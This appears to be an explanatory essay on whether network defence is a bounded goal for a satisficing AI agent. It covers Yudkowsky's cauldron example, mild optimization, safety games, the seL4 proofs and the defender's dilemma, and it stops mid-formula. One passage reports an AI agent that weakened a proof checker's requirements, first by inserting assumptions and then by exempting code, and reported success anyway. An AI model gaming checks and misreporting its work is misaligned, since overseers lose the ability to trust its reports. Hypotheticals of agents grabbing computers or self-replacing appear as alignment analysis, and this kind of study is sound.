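# Whether defence is a bounded goal that a satisficing AI agent can fully achieve

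## What it would mean for defence to be a bounded goal

A bounded goal is one that an agent can finish with limited means, and people disagree about whether defence is one. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its computer network and tells it to keep intruders out. The agent can read logs, scan machines for malicious software, install updates, reset passwords and disconnect devices. After a day of work it has found nothing suspicious. It could stop there, or it could scan everything again, rebuild every machine from a clean copy, or start watching the companies whose software the hospital runs. Each extra step would make a break-in a little less likely, so it is unclear when the agent may stop. This matters because one family of proposals for safer AI relies on agents that do enough and then stop, and a hospital would want to know whether such an agent can protect it from an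 attacker who keeps trying.

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word in 1956 to describe how people and firms choose. The classical theory of choice assumed a decision maker who knows every option and can calculate what follows from each. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) instead described a decision maker who has to search for options, forms some aspiration about how good an option he should find, and takes the first one that meets it. A maximiser, by contrast, always prefers the option with the highest expected score (the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities), however small the gain.

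Simon added that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. That may suit someone selling a house, but an agent whose standard fell during a wave of attacks would accept less protection just when the hospital needed more. The AI proposals relevant here instead start from a standard that the designer sets and holds fixed.

### The cauldron and the network

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a definition of a bounded goal, which he calls a task, that later writers took up. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which hosted much of his writing, defines a task as a goal that an agent can achieve to the greatest possible degree with limited effort, in a limited region of space and over a limited period. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task,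 because more effort always produces more paperclips.

Yudkowsky's main example is a goal that looks bounded but isn't. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps hauling buckets until the workshop floods. A more careful Mickey could give the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The goal would then concern one container and a fixed period, a few buckets should earn the top score, and overfilling would earn nothing extra.

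The trouble comes from uncertainty. The broom cannot observe its score directly. It has a camera and a memory, and either might be faulty, so when the cauldron looks full the broom's probability that it is full comes close to 1 without reaching it. (Statisticians know this as Cromwell's rule: a reasoner should not assign a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact.) With a score of 1 or 0, the expected score of a policy is simply the probability that it succeeds. One more bucket raises that probability by some tiny amount, and so does a second bucket, or a guard posted beside the cauldron. The result is an endless series of policies, each more laborious than the one before, with

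E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

where U is the score and π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies. A maximiser climbs this series for as long as it has anything left to spend. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, put a figure on it in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*: a broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has spare resources will still use them, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The cap limits what any outcome can be worth. It puts no limit on how hard the broom will work to make the outcome more certain.

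The hospital example works the same way. The agent scores 1 if no intruder gains access to the hospital's machines before 31 December, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it begins with an 8% chance of failure and, for simplicity, that each further round of checks and repairs halves the remaining chance. Its expected score rises from 0.92 to about 0.99992 after ten rounds. A maximiser still runs an eleventh round for a gain of roughly 0.00004, and a twelfth for half as much. If scanning stops helping, it looks for other ways to reduce the risk, such as checking the staff's home computers. The agent also has more reason to doubt its success than the broom does, because a skilled intruder tries to leave the logs looking clean. The agent might therefore see nothing suspicious even if it had already failed.

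Yudkowsky proposes changing the rule for choosing a policy while keeping the score the same. Under the new rule, the agent accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. The broom can then find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and do no more. In the hospital, one round of checks brings the expected score to 0.96, so the agent may stop. The policy that reaches 0.99992 is also acceptable, but it no longer counts as better, so there is no endless series of ever more preferred policies. Arbital says only that such a rule appears to be a task "so far as we know".

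The capped score and the accepted probability are easy to confuse because both contain a threshold. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which translates Simon's ideas into a form that proof-checking software can verify, represents an aspiration level as a function equal to 1 when an outcome exceeds a reference point and 0 when it does not. This is a sound definition of a satisfactory outcome, but an agent that maximises the function's expected value will flood the workshop, because the function is the same kind of score that Mickey gave the broom.

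Another repair would keep the maximiser but penalise effort, so that the agent stops when the penalty for another round exceeds the gain. Simon recalled an early version of this idea in economics, George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, in which the buyer of a used car keeps looking until the cost of looking further matches the return. Simon objected that a decision maker who finds the original choice too complicated can hardly estimate the marginal return on more searching. In the hospital's case, the penalties must also cover every kind of harm the agent's work can cause. If the designer penalises computing time but forgets the hours in which a ward cannot open its records, the agent will ignore those hours when deciding whether to continue.

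### Where a defensive goal can stay open

The definition of a task limits its space, time and effort, and the cauldron example shows that the required level of success needs a limit too. A defensive goal can therefore be unbounded in any of these four respects.

| Part of the goal | Left open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Area protected | The hospital's data, wherever copies exist | The 3,000 machines in the hospital's inventory |
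| Period | From now on | Until 31 December |
| Level of success | As safe as possible | At least a 95% chance of no intrusion |
| Effort | Whatever helps | 400 hours of computing time, on the hospital's own systems |

Ordinary instructions to a defender tend to fall in the middle column. In another talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky compared the modest-looking cauldron score with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The inaction clause would require a robot to optimize everything in space and time. "Keep intruders out" is similarly open-ended, because it makes the agent answerable for what other people do, wherever they are and whenever they act.

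Bounding one part of the goal does not bound the others. Mickey fixed the area and the deadline, but the effort kept growing because he left the level of success open. A limit on the area *protected* also does not limit where the agent acts. An agent responsible for 3,000 machines might decide that the surest way to protect them is to break into the computers of suspected attackers.

The aspiration level also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule that values each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which the agent chose it by the amount its results exceed or fall short of the aspiration level. Once an action exceeds the level, choosing it more often raises its value, and the agent settles on it. The paper shows that if the level is too high for any action to meet, the agent keeps switching, because each action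 loses value the more often it is chosen. Choosing among a few repeated options is far simpler than running a network, but the same point applies. If no available policy gives the hospital a 95% chance of a clean year, a satisficer that may not lower its standard has no more reason to stop than a maximiser.

Even when a goal sets a fixed, achievable level of success, it may not limit the effort an agent puts into reaching it. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability, and the rule forbids neither that nor damage that happens after 1 pm. The hospital's agent could satisfy its rule by cutting every ward off from the network, or by leaving the systems unusable on 1 January. Arbital adds that an agent with a bounded top-level goal may still have an unbounded component, such as one that tries to improve its use of memory as far as possible. In a security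 agent, the component might be a log analyser that keeps taking computing power from other systems to improve its detection rate.

### Two things called satisficing

These gaps exist because people use "satisficing" for two different restrictions. One is a modest standard for the result, under which the agent accepts a 95% chance of a clean year and does not insist on 99.99%. The other, called mild optimization, limits how hard the agent searches for a plan and how far it pushes the plan it finds. In the standard example, from the encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization*, an agent asked for a pink car paints one car pink and then stops, because nothing drives it to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

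In Simon's account the two restrictions occur together. His decision maker has an aspiration level, which is a standard for the result, and stops searching at the first option that meets it. For a person, easy options usually come to mind before extreme ones, so a modest standard leads to a modest plan. A capable machine need not search in that order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested building agents that satisfice in Simon's sense, and Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, describe the flaw, which Bostrom acknowledged. If a clever system has the goal of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible. That strategy would meet the finite standard without being at all mild.

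*Mild optimization* concludes that a threshold on expected score allows mild plans but doesn't require them. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of success, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets it, and so might a plan in which the agent replaces itself with a maximiser. The hospital could set a low standard and still get an agent that takes over every computer it can reach, because the agent found that plan first.

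The opposite combination, a strict standard with a limited search, is also possible. For the pumps that deliver drugs to patients, the hospital might demand a 99.99% chance of no interference but let the agent consider only the measures in the hospital's security manual. The agent might then find no acceptable plan, and somebody would have to decide whether to widen the search or relax the standard. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of the actions that an ordinary, trusted source would produce, restricts the search in a related way but does not guarantee the result.

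Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality helps explain the difference. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the given goals under the given conditions, whatever thinking led to it, while procedural rationality concerns the quality of the thinking. An accepted probability of 95% applies to a policy's expected result, whereas a limit on search applies to how the agent arrives at the policy.

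The rest of the dispute about defence depends on distinguishing a modest standard from a limited search. Evidence that attackers exploit any defence that is less than excellent is evidence against a modest standard, but a limited search might still find an excellent defence. Evidence that a limited search misses weaknesses a determined attacker finds counts against mild optimization, but a more thorough agent could still have a standard at which it stops.

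### Why limit the search at all

People want mild agents because hard optimization finds the errors in a stated goal. Soares illustrated this by listing some of what Mickey actually cared about: 1 for a full cauldron, minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, and much more. The broom's score included only the first item. Similarly, the hospital's score counts intrusions but leaves out whether a doctor can open a patient's records at three in the morning. An agent that compares a handful of ordinary plans will seldom meet one where that omission matters, but an agent that searches every possible plan for the last fraction of a percent will find the one that locks everyone, including doctors, out of the network. In the same talk, Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls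 will often push the others to extreme values.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses this worry to argue for a general limit. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes for it. The paper argues that a trained system always deviates somewhat from its stated objective, that the stated objective always deviates somewhat from what the developer intended, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization it will take for those gaps to cause failure.

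The argument depends on what is known about the gap between the stated score and the intended score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from an error with a known bound across every feasible policy. If the two scores never differ by more than ε for any policy, then the policy that maximises the stated score has an intended score at most 2ε below that of the best available policy, because the stated score may be ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. With ε at 0.01, the hospital could let its agent optimise without limit and lose no more than 0.02, provided that the intended score leaves out nothing critical. But a hospital has no such bound, because it tests its agent only against attacks that somebody has thought of, and hard optimisation leads to policies that nobody has tested.

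Testing helps least against deliberate manipulation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) orders the ways a measure can fail by the amount of optimization at which they tend to appear, and puts adversarial failure last. An adversary has no reason to start manipulating a measure until the tests are over, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimization appears only once that optimization is powerful enough. A hospital network, however, has human adversaries from the start.

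The case for mild agents still rests far more on argument than on experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's survey of safety methods, acknowledged that researchers had not tested most ways of limiting optimization in frontier AI systems. It named one exception, a training method that rewards an agent for steps that a trusted overseer judges to be sound. It was unknown how much the other methods would reduce performance, and a defender that performs worse may miss an intruder.

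There are three views of when the hospital's agent may stop. The first is that defence can be completed, because a network is finite and a defender that has closed the ways into it has finished, apart from keeping them closed. The second is that how much the defender must do depends on the attacker's search. This view often relies on the defender's dilemma, the claim that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success. The third is that defence is a bounded goal only after someone has chosen an acceptable level of risk and the period over which it applies.

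## The view that defence can be completed

On the first view, the hospital's agent can finish some of its work for good. Some defences, unlike repeated scans, rule out a whole kind of attack, so further effort against that kind of attack gains nothing. The strongest form of this view is that defenders could protect the most important parts of a network in this way. An agent that does enough and stops would then protect those parts as well as one that never stops. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has argued for a similar conclusion for a different reason, claiming that software defects are finite.

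### A map with six states

Computer scientists model this kind of defence as a safety game. The game has a map of states, arrows for the possible moves, and two players. Each state belongs to the player who moves there. The defender wins if play never enters a forbidden state, however long it continues. A small map for the hospital could look like this:

| State | Who moves | Where play can go next |
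|---|---|---|
| Normal | Attacker | Normal; Password stolen |
| Password stolen | Defender | Normal (reset the password); Account suspended (block the account); Ward infected (do nothing) |
| Account suspended | Attacker | Account suspended; Password stolen (a second account) |
| Ward infected | Attacker | Ward infected; Administrator lost |
| Administrator lost | Defender | Records copied, whatever the defender does |
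| Records copied | Nobody | Forbidden |

The defender works backwards from the forbidden state, "Records copied". It removes that state from the map, then removes every state from which the attacker can force play into the removed part. Where the attacker moves, the defender removes the state if any arrow leads into the removed part, because the attacker can choose that arrow. Where the defender moves, it removes the state only if all the arrows lead there.

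In the first round, the defender removes Administrator lost, whose only arrow leads to Records copied. In the second, it removes Ward infected, because the attacker can go from there to Administrator lost. The third round removes nothing. Password stolen has an arrow to Ward infected, but the defender chooses the move there and has two better ones. From Normal and Account suspended, the attacker can only stay put or reach Password stolen. The safe set is therefore Normal, Account suspended and Password stolen.

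*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains why the procedure works. If the procedure has removed a state by round *i*, the attacker can force play from there to a forbidden state in at most *i* steps. On a finite map, the removals must eventually stop. Every remaining state where the defender moves then has at least one arrow to another safe state, and the defender wins by always taking such an arrow.

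On this map, the whole strategy is never to ignore a stolen password. Resetting it and suspending the account are equally good. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) shows that a ban on the arrows leading out of the safe set captures every winning strategy, and that computing the ban takes time proportional to the number of arrows. Finding the best strategy can be much harder. According to *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012), a computer can find the safe set in polynomial time, but finding the smallest winning strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large map.

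A satisficing defender loses nothing in a safety game, because any strategy that stays inside the safe set succeeds with probability 1 against every possible attacker. Unlike the broom, which could always find a better policy, the defender cannot improve on this. It can therefore meet the strictest possible standard with a very limited search, since taking the first safe move it finds protects the records as well as comparing every safe move would.

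The agent has finished the planning, but it still has to act. If attackers steal a password every week, it must reset or suspend an account every week.

### What a good-enough strategy costs to find

A hospital also cares about disruption, since every reset interrupts somebody's work. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, studied games in which each move has a whole-number cost. They asked whether it is easier to find a strategy that keeps the total under a limit than to find the lowest total a player can guarantee. Later costs count for less, so the total cost of a play is

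w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the costs of successive moves and d is a discount factor greater than 1. One player tries to keep the total down while the other tries to push it up.

Value iteration, the usual way to find the optimum, works out the best total for a game of one move, then two moves, and so on. Bansal and colleagues proved that, for a discount factor of 2 or more, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of states. Each round involves checking every arrow, so the work grows with the number of states times the number of arrows, and faster still once the time needed for arithmetic on long numbers is included.

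Lowering the goal does not by itself reduce this work. Even if value iteration stops as soon as it shows whether the player can meet the limit, in the worst case it takes as long as finding the optimum. This is because the method is slow when the limit is close to the optimum, and nobody knows the optimum in advance.

A different method gives a real saving when d is a whole number. As a simplified example, suppose each move costs between 0 and 5, d is 2 and the limit is 3. The agent starts with a budget of 3. After each move it subtracts the cost and doubles the remainder, because the next move's cost will count half as much. A first move costing 1 leaves 2, which becomes 4. If the budget falls below 0, the agent has broken the limit. If the budget reaches 10, the agent can never break the limit, because even a cost of 5 on every later move adds up to only 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10.

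The budget can take only ten values between those two outcomes, the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The agent can therefore add the budget to the map, so that "ward 3 offline, budget 4" is one state, and mark every state with a broken budget as forbidden. This turns the problem into a safety game, which the agent solves by removing states as before. With a discount factor of 1.5, the budget could take ever finer fractions, and there might be infinitely many states.

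This method's work grows in proportion to the number of states plus arrows, times the largest cost, times the written length of the limit. Bansal and colleagues compared the methods on about 290 games, ranging from 3 to more than 50,000 states. The optimising program solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the satisficing program also solved much larger ones. When they repeatedly doubled the size of a game, the satisficing program's running time grew roughly in proportion.

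The satisficing method can also be combined with other requirements. A hospital could require that disruption stay under the limit and that every ward the agent disconnects eventually come back online. Earlier research showed that optimal strategies cannot, in general, accommodate such requirements.

These results concern the effort of finding a strategy on a known, finite map where the defender sees every move, whereas a real intruder tries to stay hidden. The games came from a collection of logic problems with randomly assigned costs. The satisficer may also accept more disruption than necessary, such as a total of 3 where 1 was possible, which is less convenient for the staff but no less safe.

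### A cipher and a kernel

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved in 1949 that an encryption method called the one-time pad leaks nothing about a message, no matter how much computing power an eavesdropper has. Suppose the hospital wants to send a ward number from 0 to 9. It adds a secret random digit, the key, and sends only the last digit of the sum. If the ward is 7 and the key is 5, the sum is 12, so the hospital sends 2.

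An eavesdropper who sees the 2 can try all ten keys, but each gives a different ward. Key 5 gives ward 7, key 4 gives ward 8, and so on. All ten keys are equally likely, so the chance of seeing a 2 is one in ten whichever ward the hospital meant. In symbols, P(c | m) = 1/10 for every message m and every transmitted digit c. By Bayes' rule, P(m | c) = P(m), so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the ward from the digit, however much computing power they have.

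The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. If the hospital uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one transmission from the other, which cancels the key and reveals the difference between the messages. Shannon also proved that no shorter key gives perfect secrecy, so the hospital has to deliver and guard a key as long as all the text it sends. The proof covers only reading messages, not altering them. An attacker who changes the 2 to a 3 sends the doctor to ward 8 without knowing what the message was.

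The second finished defence is seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of the machine, so an attacker who takes it over usually takes over everything. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that everything seL4 does matches a precise mathematical description of what it should do. According to seL4's website, the proof also rules out buffer overflows and several other common programming errors, although not every property has been proved for every type of processor.

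One security proof shows that no program can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, and another shows that no program can change data unless the policy lets it. These proofs resemble the safe set because, if the system starts in a permitted arrangement, every kernel operation leads to another permitted arrangement. No sequence of requests from a malicious program can therefore lead to a forbidden one.

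DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. In 2013, a red team (professional hackers hired to attack) broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it elsewhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages. They first ran the old software inside a virtual machine on top of seL4, then split it into compartments with limited connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the critical parts, such as communication and cryptography, and left the camera software, which they expected to contain flaws, in its own compartment.

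*HACMS*, DARPA's account of the programme, reports that the red team then spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. The organisers next gave the team control of the camera's compartment, but the team could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team attacked again during a flight with people on board, and the helicopter kept flying normally. Klein and colleagues add that the attackers had all the code and documentation, so the defence did not rely on secrecy.

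The trials are good evidence that a verified kernel can contain an intruder, but they do not show that the whole helicopter was proved secure. DARPA writes that mathematics guaranteed the hackers would stay in the camera's compartment. Klein and colleagues are more careful. They write that most of the software had no proof of correctness, that the network component was ordinary code, and that the link between the individual proofs and the security of the whole system remained informal. Six weeks is also short compared with the years that a government's hackers might spend.

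### Proofs written by AI agents

Few systems have such proofs, mainly because people had to write them by hand. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Going into 2026, AI systems could do only a small part of that work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had the best earlier result, proving 27.06% of 340 theorems from the seL4 proof. The paper's own, much smaller model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The scores are not directly comparable because the two sets of theorems differ. The new model was also given the theorem statements, along with helpful definitions and intermediate results that people had already written. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two general reasoning models still could not correctly use one of the seL4 proof's specialised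 commands.

By the autumn, AI agents had helped prove an entire kernel correct. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so the researchers did not have to read it, but they did have to design it, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

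Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of permitted errors, even if the power fails and the machine restarts. Unverified programs can run in a sandbox without corrupting the kernel. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything, or that one program cannot read another's secrets. The seL4 proofs do cover secrecy to some extent. The fall from 20 person-years to 102 days is therefore only a rough guide to how much less work proofs now take.

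*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives another indication of how much work it takes to produce verified software. Philipp had AI agents write and verify encryption code and communication software at secunet, a German security company. The checking program confirmed 49,280 conditions. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. He calls this comparison illustrative only. For most of the software, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but do not show that the code computes the right answer.

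Writing a proof seems ideal for a satisficing agent because passing the checker gives it a clear stopping point. Philipp's agent reached that point by weakening what it had to prove. When it could not prove some conditions, it inserted a command that made the checker assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, it marked parts of the code as exempt from checking. A person had to catch both tricks.

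### The attacker's chain of steps

Even without a proof, a defender may have an easier job than the defender's dilemma suggests, because breaking in is usually only the first step. An intruder who wants the hospital's records may then have to explore the network, obtain more passwords, move to other machines, find the records and copy them out. The agent can stop the attack if it notices any one of these steps in time.

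An agent can defend well against an attack with many steps even if it usually misses each one. Suppose the attack takes ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets through all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Noticing each step about 26% of the time would bring this below 5%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.049.

The independence assumption matters a great deal because, if the intruder's first step is to switch off the logs, the other nine may all go unnoticed, and the chance of success stays near 80%. An attacker with only an 11% chance per attempt who can start afresh seven times is also more likely than not to succeed at least once. Bianco argues in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an article for the security-monitoring software company Splunk, that detection may make a fresh start harder. Once defenders have identified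 an attacker's tools, they can share what they know and block those tools elsewhere.

Bianco also explains that AI weakens the defender's position because an AI agent can complete in minutes a chain that used to take days or weeks. A human analyst may therefore see the alarm only after the records have gone. The agent may leave more traces than a careful human would, but they arrive faster than people can read them. Bianco gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Either way, the chain gives the defender a good chance of success, but not the guarantee that the safe set provides.

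### When the map leaves out a move

That guarantee holds only for the system the defender has modelled. Suppose an attacker discovers a flaw in the hospital's scanner software and can infect a ward without stealing a password. The map gains two arrows, from Normal and from Account suspended to Ward infected. The first two rounds of removal go as before. In the third, Normal and Account suspended disappear, because the attacker can now go from either to Ward infected. In the fourth, Password stolen disappears too, since all three of its arrows lead to removed states. Nothing is left. The earlier calculation contained no mistake, and the agent may have followed its rule perfectly. (Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, raises a related worry, that a defender needs as much variety in its responses as the attacker has in its moves.)

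Verified software has failed in several such ways. Sometimes the people or agents specifying correct behaviour leave something out. One of Philipp's agents swapped two inputs while deriving encryption keys for a remote-login program. Every proof succeeded because no condition specified the order of the inputs, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with another implementation.

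A flaw can also lie in the software that a verified program runs on. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how another agent attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive-opening code, for which nobody had written a proof.

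Even the proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug in all its stable versions up to 4.33.1. The security company reported that the next release candidate included a patch.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers take for granted, including that the processor works as described, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and that other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes, so a successful attack of this kind would not contradict the proof.

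A defender could respond by using a larger model, but if that model includes quantities that can grow without bound, it may have infinitely many states. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) notes that removing states step by step may never end in that case.

The developers of seL4 can reasonably reply that a proof lets people examine a short list of assumptions one by one, instead of searching thousands of lines of code for flaws. The lean-zip test supports this, since both flaws were outside the verified part. For the hospital, this suggests putting the drug pumps and patient records behind a verified kernel, as Boeing did with its flight controls, and accepting that the office computers will have flaws.

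A maximiser would keep testing processors and questioning suppliers because of the remaining doubt, while a satisficer with a standard of 95% can stop once it is, say, 99% sure of the proof's assumptions. But the evidence for that 99% has to come from outside the proof, such as from red-team trials or the record of similar systems, and neither reveals much about a kind of attack that nobody has yet invented.

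## The view that the attacker sets the amount of work

On the second view, the hospital can choose which machines to protect, for how long and to what standard, but attackers partly determine how much work this takes. The hours its agent needs to reach a 95% chance of no intrusion depend on how many people are trying to get in, how long they keep trying and what methods they think of. Suppose 400 hours of computing time were enough last year and attackers search ten times as hard this year. The goal hasn't changed, but the agent must now either exceed its 400-hour budget or miss the standard.

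### One success is enough

The usual argument for this view is the defender's dilemma, with its slogan that an attacker needs only one success. Recent policy reports still start from it. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts it among attackers' structural advantages. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) agrees, and adds that the dilemma has favoured attackers most in complex systems that keep changing.

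The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *Core Collapse* (2026) that the attacker, rather than the defender, has the bounded problem. An attacker picks a small part of the network, searches it and stops at the first path that works. The defender has to deal with the whole network, including old systems that nobody has switched off. In Simon's terms, the attacker can satisfice, because any way in will do.

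Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 heads of information security for *The Defender's Dilemma*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. The interviewees felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The report attributes this advantage to surprise. Defenders rarely leave a known hole open for long, so attackers often need to find one that the defenders do not know about or are not watching. New defences also lead to new attacks. When companies learned to recognise malicious programs by their code, attackers wrote programs that change their code as they spread. Companies then began looking for suspicious behaviour, and attackers worked on behaving less suspiciously.

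This version of the dilemma is milder than the slogan. Libicki and colleagues assume that criminals weigh the effort of breaking in against the gain, so a hospital may escape their attention without being impenetrable. Only a defender facing a determined state intelligence agency has to be nearly impenetrable. They also think defenders would eventually win if software and networks stopped changing. The dilemma therefore depends on who is attacking and how often the hospital replaces its systems.

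Physical security has the same difficulty with fixed standards. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how laboratories certify locks and vaults. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes without testing it against bumping, a technique that opens a lock with a specially cut key and a tap. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. A modern angle grinder can also open some vaults certified for ten minutes in much less time than that. These locks and vaults still met the standard, but meeting it no longer meant that they would keep burglars out.

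### What 95% demands

Suppose the hospital blocks 99.9% of attempts to break in. If 1,000 attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. A defence that fails once in a thousand attempts is therefore more likely than not to fail somewhere in a thousand attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *f*, the hospital survives *n* attempts with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For this to be at least 95%, *f* can be no more than about 0.05/*n*. The hospital can let through at most one attempt in 20,000 if it expects 1,000 attempts, and one in 20 million if it expects a million. A fixed 95% target therefore requires a quality of defence that rises in proportion to the number of attempts, which the attackers choose.

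This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If an attacker emails the hospital the same malicious file 1,000 times and the hospital's filter recognises it once, the filter will recognise it every time, so the attacker has effectively made one attempt. If the attacker instead tries 20 methods 50 times each, and each method has a 0.1% chance of working, the hospital survives with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

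An average block rate can mislead in the same way. If there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody has switched the filter off, and it otherwise blocks everything, it blocks 99.9% of attempts on average. The hospital then has a 99.9% chance of surviving any number of attempts. More generally, if the failure rate is uncertain but stays the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of survival is at least as high as it would be if each attempt independently had the average failure rate.

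But attackers who learn from their failures can do better than that calculation suggests. They may learn something about the filter's rules from each rejected file, so the thousandth file may have a much better chance than the first. The National Academies experts expect AI agents to be good at this, because they can test unusual cases and change tactics quickly. The *n* in the formula should therefore count new methods, and proponents of the second view think this number has no natural limit. They describe the attacker's search as open-ended, with no fixed list of methods and no set stopping point.

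### Paths and layers

A hospital can make up for many attempts by putting several defences on each path. The Cloud Security Alliance combines the two effects in one formula:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers *b*)

where *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past a given layer, and ∏ means multiplying the terms together. The attacker has to pass every layer on a path but needs only one path. If a path has three layers, each of which an attacker passes 10% of the time, the attacker gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is about 9.5%.

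The hospital would narrowly miss its 95% standard in that case. A fourth layer of the same quality on every path would cut the chance of a breach to about 1%. If the number of paths then grew tenfold, a fifth layer on each would bring the chance back to about 1%. Since one more layer can offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's options, the formula is less discouraging than the slogan that an attacker needs only one success.

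Real paths, however, are not equally well defended. In one of the Alliance's examples, an attacker who goes straight for a company's database has a one in a billion chance of success. An attacker who instead tricks a developer into giving up a personal computer gets past the email filter with probability 0.01, gets past the computer's own protection with probability 0.05, and then finds usable passwords with probability 0.9. The combined probability is 0.00045, which is 450,000 times that of the direct attack, so spending more on the database would barely change the total chance of a breach. The Alliance says that its figures are illustrative and that such quantities may never be measurable, so the example shows how the risks combine but not how large they are.

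As with the attacker's chain of steps, the multiplication assumes independence, which fails if one stolen administrator password gets an attacker past several layers at once.

### One attacker against ten million hours

Anderson made a stronger argument for the second view in 2001, in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test the program for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the program's source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

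With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian, who has done ten thousand times as much work, has found about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug, and he will almost certainly lose. The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what its assumptions imply. Anderson gives 10,000 and 1% in the 2008 edition of his textbook, in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*.

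The general formula is simple. If testing finds a particular flaw at a rate of *r* per hour, then after *H* hours the probability that testers have found it is

1 − exp(−*rH*)

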